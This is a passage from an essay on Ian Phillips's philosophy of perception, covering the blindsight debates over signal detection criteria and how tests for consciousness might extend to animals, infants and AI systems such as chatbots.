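| Four | Almost clear image | 8 | 3 |
| Four | Weak glimpse | 3 | 9 |
| Four | Not seen | 0 | 3 |

When GR could choose between only two answers, she classed 26 of 33 letters as unseen. When she had four answers, she classed only three as unseen, and she was more accurate when she reported a clearer image. But the numbers are small, and some of her visual cortex may have survived. Phillips therefore also cites SL, whose brain damage has been mapped carefully. When SL could answer only "seen" or "guessed", she answered "guessed" on some trials of a kind she would describe as weak experiences on a finer scale. When she reported no experience on that scale, she performed at chance.

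In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau object that SL performed at chance on four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. She may have been aware that something had appeared, but that awareness did not help her identify it. SL's results therefore show that a two-answer scale can hide weak experience, but not that such experience explains what blindsight patients can do.

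### Why "qualitatively degraded" is not "faint"

Blindsight patients seem to see no colour or shape at all, whereas they would see faint colours and blurred shapes if blindsight were just a dim version of ordinary vision. Iona Alexander and Cowey found in 2010 that GY could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly if it appeared suddenly, but not if they uncovered it slowly. He told red from blue 92% of the time, but 48% of the time if he opened his eyes only after the patch had appeared. He explained that red gave him a stronger feeling than green. Phillips takes such results to mean that GY is aware of how much something stands out from its surroundings, but not of its colour.

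Kentridge's *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?* describes similar gaps. DB could tell an X from an O but not a triangle pointing up from one pointing down. The two triangles consist of the same lines, so he was probably detecting the directions of lines without combining them into a shape. When a white section extends a black bar upwards on a grey background, most people see upward motion, but blindsight patients report downward motion.

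The patients' descriptions fit this picture. GY compared moving stimuli to "a black shadow moving on a black background". DB had a feeling that the O was "smooth" and the X "jagged". During one experiment with weak stimuli, GY remarked that his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips replies that unawareness does not come in degrees, so GY must have been describing some very dim awareness as unawareness. A person whose experience contains no objects, shapes or colours might well deny seeing anything. Phillips suspects that GY also had other motives for denying awareness. He had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and his importance to science depended on performing without awareness.

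Kentridge draws a more cautious conclusion from much of the same evidence. He thinks any experience based on these abilities would probably be unintelligible as vision, and that we would need a strong argument to call it visual when patients say it is not. GY could match colours between his good and blind fields, but when asked whether they looked alike, he said, "Nothing is the same; I just know I can do this match."

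Phillips himself used this evidence differently in the debate with Block, arguing that blindsight lacks the perceptual constancies and so is not perception in Burge's sense. In the later paper he calls it conscious vision. The two claims are compatible if vision can be conscious without meeting Burge's definition, which Phillips accepted only for the sake of argument. On either claim, blindsight is not unconscious perception. But the lack of constancies is no reason to think that patients experience anything.

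### Azzopardi and Cowey's comparison of two tasks

Caution alone should not change d′, and Azzopardi and Cowey used this in 1997 to test whether blindsight is like normal vision near its limits. Under the √2 rule, d′ in a choice between two intervals should be about 1.41 times d′ in a yes/no task, if we calculate both the same way. Healthy observers' results fit this rule, and so did GY's in his good field. With static stimuli in his blind field, his sensitivity in the two-interval task was higher than the rule predicted from his yes/no sensitivity. The 1998 study confirmed this with striped patterns at four contrasts between 65% and 95%. The rule did hold when the stimuli moved.

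GY therefore seemed to have information that he could use to choose between intervals but not to say whether anything was there. We would expect this if the information were unconscious, and his caution cannot explain it. The result also doesn't depend on assuming that the signal and noise curves are equally wide, because, as Michel and Lau note, the 1997 study traced GY's performance across several levels of response.

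Phillips replies that GY's criterion shifts from trial to trial, an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed in 2001. Such shifts would lower his measured sensitivity only in the yes/no task. Suppose his true d′ is 1 and his criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1. This variation adds to the noise in the evidence, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The total standard deviation is then √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so his d′ will appear to be 1/1.41, or 0.71. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that GY's answers depended on his previous ones in a way that suggests an unstable criterion.

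It is less clear why GY's criterion should be unstable only for static stimuli. Phillips suggests that people stabilise their criteria through practice, and that GY has had little practice using static stimuli in his blind field because he relies on his good one. He admits that this is speculative. Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that patients use motion more than static stimuli in everyday life. In their view, GY's criterion is unstable because he has no conscious experience of the static stimuli to guide it. Both explanations fit the result, so it no longer establishes that the information was unconscious, but it doesn't support Phillips's view either.

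### Michel and Lau's objection

Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but argue that this awareness falls far short of what patients can do. They rely on a 2011 experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he was equally accurate on both sides. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so general caution is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But his bets there were less closely related to whether he was right, so he knew he was doing well overall without knowing on which trials.

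Phillips had already argued that equal accuracy does not imply similar experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, while other drivers go by its colour. GY may likewise use a different kind of experience in each field and be reluctant to call one of them awareness. Michel and Lau respond that his reported awareness also varies within the blind field, depending on where a stimulus appears or how fast it moves, without matching changes in his accuracy. They add that if he were merely unused to strange experiences, years of testing should have taught him to judge them better.

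Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion affects only what people are willing to report. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but we don't have faint experiences of elephants all day. Some sensory activity must therefore be too weak to produce any experience. They call the level needed for experience a perceptual criterion, and suggest that brain damage has left it far too high in blindsight. As evidence that measured criteria can reflect perception, they cite illusions that change both what people see and the measured criterion, and a mouse study in which changing activity in the primary visual cortex had a similar effect.

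Phillips had considered this possibility in his original paper. He is willing to say that the visual system makes decisions with its own criteria, but he distinguishes these from the criteria a person uses in answering. His main argument is that patients acknowledged more awareness after changes in instructions or answer options, which are more likely to affect what people say than what they see. This argument is persuasive for the change from "see" to "aware", though Michel and Lau suggest that patients may have learned to notice bodily effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements. It is less persuasive for the difference between 43% and 3%, because GY was answering the same question about both fields.

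Michel and Lau ask what could convince someone who treats every criterion effect as a matter of response. Such a person could never accept that two conditions matched in sensitivity differ in awareness. Phillips does not go quite that far. In his commentary on methods, he lists whether and how to separate the two kinds of criterion as one of the questions the field still has to answer.

### Later criticism

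Brogaard and Gatzia argue that forced-choice tasks remove response bias, so bias cannot explain the evidence for unconscious perception. This misses Phillips's point, since he agrees that GY's forced choices are unbiased but thinks GY's denials of awareness are biased.

Their argument about colour is stronger. They compare GY to someone at a football match who identifies the Swedish fans by their blue and yellow face paint without visually experiencing their nationality. GY, they argue, identifies red by a feeling that usually accompanies it, so he is conscious of the feeling but perceives the colour unconsciously. Alexander and Cowey's experiment makes this doubtful. When the patch appeared gradually, GY had no feeling and could no longer name the colour. His brain must process wavelength to produce the feeling, but there is no sign that he can use colour information without the feeling.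 The result supports Phillips's view that a single conscious signal explains what GY can do, although it doesn't settle whether the feeling is visual.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions a broader use of blindsight in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026). Michel and Lau hold that researchers should compare conscious and unconscious perception at equal levels of performance, and they cite blindsight as evidence that people can perform well without awareness. Schwitzgebel compares this to studying whether height helps basketball players while holding the length of their bones constant. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, so height can vary while bone length stays the same, but bone length still accounts for most of a person's height. Similarly, a strong signal may be part of what makes a perception conscious, even if GY sometimes performs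 well without awareness. Matching performance might then remove much of the difference researchers set out to study.

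## Animals, infants and machines: extending tests to subjects whose reports are missing or in doubt

Infants and octopuses can't describe what they feel, even in the odd terms that GY and the other blindsight patients used, and a chatbot fluently describes feelings that it may not have. To study such subjects, researchers need evidence of consciousness other than verbal reports, and so far they have had to justify using that evidence by studying people who can talk.

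### Consciousness as a natural kind

In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012) suggested treating consciousness as a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share an underlying nature that we can discover. He proposed this as a way to test for consciousness in subjects whose reports are missing or in doubt. He hoped it would also solve the methodological puzzle, the problem that evidence of experience is equally evidence of access. His model is water, which people first identified as a clear, odourless liquid that they could drink. Once chemists knew that water was H₂O, they could recognise ice as the same substance even though it isn't a liquid.

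Researchers would start with evidence that Shea considers relatively uncontroversial: a person says they perceived something, presses a button to distinguish it from something else, uses information about it to plan a voluntary action, or consciously remembers it later. Any of these can mislead, and researchers may trust them more or less as they learn more. Discriminations and voluntary actions also provide some initial evidence about consciousness in infants and other animals.

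Researchers would use this evidence to assemble a large sample of states that are probably conscious, then look for further signatures that set them apart. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a subject learns that a tone predicts a puff of air even though a pause separates the two. Another is performance on a word-completion task. If experimenters flash the word "spice" and then ask for any other word beginning with "spi", people who consciously saw "spice" can avoid it, while those who did not consciously see it tend to answer "spice".

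Researchers would then check which signatures cluster, meaning that they occur together more often than chance and that finding some helps predict the rest. Infants can undergo trace conditioning without understanding instructions, so a well-supported cluster could extend the science to subjects who never report. Shea thinks that finding a single cluster would be good evidence that experience and access always occur together, and that finding two would be some evidence that one can occur without the other.

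### Phillips's objections

Phillips doubts that researchers could agree on the first step. The psychologist Anthony Marcel held that the only real criterion of experience is a person's report of having been conscious, whereas many perception researchers rely on above-chance discrimination. GY's correct guesses about stimuli he denies seeing would count as unconscious by Marcel's criterion but conscious by the other. The two resulting samples might yield different signatures and even different numbers of clusters. Phillips adds that many of Shea's candidates, including trace conditioning, look like signs of consciousness only to researchers who start from subjective reports.

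Shea also thinks it plausible that a single mechanism makes information available for reasoning, action and report. Phillips replies that there may be no such mechanism. Dennett has compared access to fame, which no single mechanism produces. Experience might lack a single mechanism too, so if researchers found only one cluster, it might belong to access alone. In that case, they would have learned nothing about whether experience requires access.

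Phillips's main objection applies even if the method works and finds two clusters. Suppose a "sensory" cluster goes with information that would become widely available if the person attended to it, and a "broadcast" cluster goes with information that is already widely available. Both sides in the existing dispute could accept this finding.

| Cluster | If experience can occur without access | If experience requires access |
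|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Experience | Preconscious processing |
| Broadcast | Access | Experience and access |

Shea prefers the reading in the middle column. He argues that our concept of consciousness refers to whatever property makes our inferences about consciousness succeed, and that the sensory cluster underlies some of those inferences. Phillips answers that the broadcast cluster underlies other inferences of this kind, so the same argument supports the reading on the right.

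The choice between readings matters a great deal for subjects who can't report. An infant with only the sensory cluster would be conscious on one reading and not on the other. But an animal with both clusters would be conscious on either, so despite the objection, Shea's method could still identify some clear cases of animal consciousness, provided researchers agreed on a starting sample.

Phillips raises a deeper doubt in his 2022 review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, a collection edited by Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar. He suggests, only as a possibility, that consciousness might be like being witty, garish or virtuous. These properties are real, but they aren't scientific kinds, and nobody expects facts about neurotransmitters to explain why a remark was witty. If consciousness is like them, there may be no underlying nature for Shea's method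 to find.

### Refining the tests step by step

More recently, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem for AI, as well as for brain injury, early development and clumps of neural tissue grown in laboratories. They concede that researchers still have no tests for many of the populations that most need them. They propose an "iterative natural kind strategy", in which researchers begin with every test that has some plausibility, look for clusters among the results, use what they find to improve the set of tests, and repeat.

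This partly answers Phillips's worry about where to begin, because the first set can include both subjective and objective measures. But the same disagreement returns when researchers decide which tests to keep. If patients like GY pass an objective test and fail a subjective one, one laboratory may conclude that the objective test is too lenient and another that the subjective test is too strict. Repeated testing does not resolve the problem of two clusters either. It could help researchers identify more precisely which signatures belong to each cluster, but they could still interpret the clusters in either way.

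In a separate defence of the natural kind strategy, Bayne and Shea argue that several objections to it fail. An adequate answer to Phillips has to give a reason for identifying one cluster rather than the other with experience, and evidence about clustering alone cannot provide that reason.

*To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (Brown, Paul and Birch, 2024) also addresses the question of where to start. Its lead author, Simon Brown, was a postdoctoral researcher with Phillips at Johns Hopkins. Including animals early would make researchers less likely to mistake peculiarities of human consciousness for features of consciousness in general. But they would still have to decide which animal behaviour counts as initial evidence of experience.

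### Can actions express a point of view?

In his 2026 commentary, Phillips argues that better experiments alone will not produce agreement. He thinks the field has plenty of theories of consciousness and needs instead to examine the assumptions that connect its measurements to experience.

One view is that researchers must rely on people's reports about their own experience. The commentary leaves open whether actions directed at the world can also express a subject's point of view. If they can, a crow that bends a wire to reach food gives us evidence of how things seem to the crow, as well as what it can do.

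Phillips appears to think that actions express a point of view. According to the abstract of his March 2026 talk, printed in the University of Maryland's *Philosophy Colloquium* announcement, conscious experience is rich and directly available for controlling intentional action, and "through our agency we disclose our minds". The abstract is about people and doesn't mention animals or machines.

A difficulty for this view is that some skilled action may draw on unconscious vision. The patient DF can see colours but is close to chance at judging the angle of a slot. Yet she can post a card through it almost as well as a healthy person. Many researchers infer that an entire visual pathway guides movement outside awareness. In the Phi Beta Kappa podcast, Block gave another example. When people reach for an object far out in their peripheral vision, their grip stays about as precise as usual,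 but they judge the object's size much less precisely. Block concludes that the vision guiding the hand is partly unconscious.

In the *Blockheads!* review, Phillips suggests that DF may not register the angle of the slot at all. She might instead keep the card's edges away from the slot's edges, as Constanze Hesse and colleagues found in 2011 that some healthy people do in a similar task. Block considers the suggestion weak, partly because DF moves her hand smoothly and without hesitation, but Hesse's subjects did too. Phillips admits that Hesse's results are only suggestive about DF, and his reply does not address the evidence about grip. Until researchers understand such cases better, they can't assume that every well-aimed movement by an animal reflects something it experiences.

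### Animals and infants

Phillips has nonetheless been willing to speak of animals as conscious. Discussing Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat in the podcast, he said he thought it was "exactly right" that bats' ability to detect and track their prey suggests they have a subjective perspective on their surroundings. He resists only the further idea that part of a bat's perspective could be unavailable to the systems the bat uses to plan and guide its actions. He also called octopuses "plausible candidates for being conscious", although their nervous systems extend throughout their bodies and our last common ancestor with them was something like a worm.

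In informal remarks about a person who avoids stones while running on a beach, Phillips said that the difference between flexibly guided movement and automatic reflex corresponds helpfully to the difference between conscious and unconscious. He didn't propose a test. Researchers could look for the same difference in how animals move, but they would first need to say how flexible an action must be to count.

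Phillips's most detailed comments on animals concern Hakwan Lau's theory of consciousness. Lau holds that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex distinguishes sensory activity that reflects the outside world from noise, and that activity becomes conscious when the mechanism marks it as genuine perception. He therefore doubts that many animals are conscious, but accepts that engineers could build fairly simple conscious robots. Phillips and Brown (2022), in a review of Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust*, ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex act effectively, since their sensory systems are presumably just as noisy as ours. If these animals filter out noise with a different mechanism, Lau has to explain why that mechanism would not produce consciousness too.

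Phillips has said very little about infants. In the *Blockheads!* review he discusses the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's example of a newborn whose autonomic system has shut down, which McLaughlin cites as a case of experience with hardly any of its usual effects. Phillips doubts that we have reliable intuitions about what such a baby experiences. He taught an undergraduate course called Animal Points of View with Brown in 2021, but his 2026 CV lists no book on animals or infants. On his website, the only book he says he is writing is a biography of the philosopher Gareth Evans.

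### Remarks on AI and integrated information theory

Phillips's best-known remark about present-day AI comes from a book review in *Science* of December 2023. The science writer George Musser had written that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E could already do things that seem to come "from deeply felt experience", and that they were starting to show a general intelligence like ours. Firestone and Phillips (2023) called him "overly credulous" and said that psychologists could have shown him the "considerable gulf" that remained. They did not explain what the gulf was. The two papers they cited, one of them from 2017, compare how people and machines learn and think, so they support the point about intelligence better than the point about feeling. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so the remark is a poor guide to what they can do now, though greater capability does not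 settle whether they feel anything.

The review deals at more length with integrated information theory, which starts from five supposedly self-evident features of experience, such as its unity, and derives from them the causal structure a conscious system must have. A quantity called Φ measures how much information the whole system has beyond what its parts have separately. Firestone and Phillips object that some of the starting points are trivial and the rest are not self-evident. They also doubt that researchers can test the theory or define Φ properly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory assigns vast amounts of consciousness to DVD players and inactive logic gates, and Firestone and Phillips call this criticism devastating.

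Phillips went further in 2025, when he and many other researchers signed *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* in *Nature Neuroscience*. The paper argues that integrated information theory is unscientific because its core claims can't be tested even in principle. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleagues replied in the same journal. They described the dispute as a clash between the paradigm of explaining consciousness by what a system computes and their own, of starting with experience and asking what kind of physical system could account for it.

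Integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, Φ, depends on how a system's physical components affect one another, so it can't be determined from a computer's behaviour or software. Defenders of the theory generally deny that conventional computers are conscious, whatever programs they run. Anyone who rejects the theory therefore loses one argument against the claim that chatbots are conscious.

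### Does consciousness need biology?

Phillips's longest discussion of machine minds, in the *Blockheads!* review, is about imaginary ones. Block uses the example of Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Data has a silicon brain, but his mental states relate to one another, and to what he senses and does, in the way everyday psychology says ours do. In another of Block's examples, a billion people with radios together control an artificial body. Many philosophers feel that this system could not be conscious. McLaughlin relies partly on that feeling to argue that Data's different physical make-up is a basic reason to deny that Data is conscious.

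Phillips finds the argument indecisive. People readily see minds in anything with a face or lifelike movement, as McLaughlin points out, but they also dehumanise those who strike them as different. The strangeness of a body run by a billion people may bias us against seeing a mind in it. Phillips himself relies on a similar intuition when he treats the result that DVD players are conscious as devastating. That intuition is perhaps safer, since a DVD player does not behave or process information as we do in any interesting respect.

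Phillips also asks why Block looks to biology. Block's early argument was that no psychology we can now conceive of explains the felt qualities of experience, so they may depend on physiology instead. Phillips points out that no physiology we can conceive of explains them either. Block can reply that we have both brains and experiences, but we are also information-processing systems. Phillips thinks that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory that fits the evidence. This would favour the view that consciousness depends on the organisation that a complete scientific psychology would describe, which a silicon system might share. He doesn't commit himself to this view, because he also raises the possibility that consciousness isn't a scientific kind.

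Two years after that review first appeared online, Phillips and Brown made the opposite point against Lau, writing that it is "not obvious" that consciousness is independent of the material that carries out the processing. They thought researchers should take evolutionary and biological theories more seriously, including those that link consciousness to circuits for managing a body's needs. The two reviews are compatible, because in each Phillips criticises a confident assumption about what consciousness depends on, without saying whether a silicon system could be conscious.

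Block is more willing to give an answer. In his replies in *Blockheads!*, he wrote that the body controlled by a billion people has no experience because it lacks the biological mechanisms underlying it, though elsewhere in the volume he wrote that we have no idea how to find out that such a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists Block among the theorists who believe that conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all, but also cites a 2024 survey in which 25% of 582 AI researchers expected it within ten years.

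### What his arguments imply for machines

Phillips has not applied his work on blindsight or the methodological puzzle to AI in print, so the implications below are inferences, not his own statements.

People who think a machine could recognise objects skilfully without experiencing anything can cite blindsight, since GY seems to do this. If Phillips is right that GY has altered conscious vision, GY is not an example of this, but it doesn't follow that machines which recognise objects are conscious. Phillips's evidence consists of GY's feelings, his descriptions and his changing answers to differently worded questions, and GY has experiences of other kinds. A finding that people experience the stimuli they can discriminate would be about people. Nothing in the study of GY bears on whether a supermarket scanner, which can tell one product from another, has experiences.

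Nartker and colleagues defend the presumption that we consciously perceive what we deliberately and correctly judge. This presumption is no easier to transfer to machines, because it applies to subjects who make deliberate judgements, and whether a program does so is part of the dispute. Flexible behaviour would not settle the matter either, because Phillips used it to separate conscious from reflexive control in a human runner, whom everyone already regards as conscious.

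The methodological puzzle more directly limits what these tests can settle. Suppose researchers found two clusters of signatures in people and then examined a program that broadcast information widely among its components but had nothing like the circulating signals of the visual cortex. A supporter of the workspace theory might call the program conscious, and Lamme would disagree. The test could not decide between them, because it came from human data that each had already explained in their own way. Examining a machine's internals instead of its reports doesn't avoid this problem, since researchers learned which internal signs to look for by studying people who report their experiences.

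A person's report is evidence of experience partly because we can't easily explain why they would make it without having the experience. But a chatbot trained on human writing has learned how people describe their feelings, and it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings.

Suppose, for illustration, that a conscious system would describe its feelings in 90% of conversations, while an unconscious system that had never encountered human talk would do so in 1%. Such a description would make the odds that the system was conscious 90 times higher. But if training on human writing led an unconscious system to describe feelings in 90% of conversations as well, a description would leave the odds unchanged. A chatbot's denial would be just as uninformative if its developers had trained it to deny having feelings.

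Children also learn to talk about feelings from other people, but they have brains and bodies like ours and cry when they are hurt, so we have reason to think they are conscious before they can talk. We have no comparable evidence about a chatbot. On Block's biological view, we could set aside what it says and ask whether it has the right mechanisms for consciousness. But to find out which mechanisms those are, researchers would again have to start with creatures they already believe to be conscious, mostly people who can describe their experiences.
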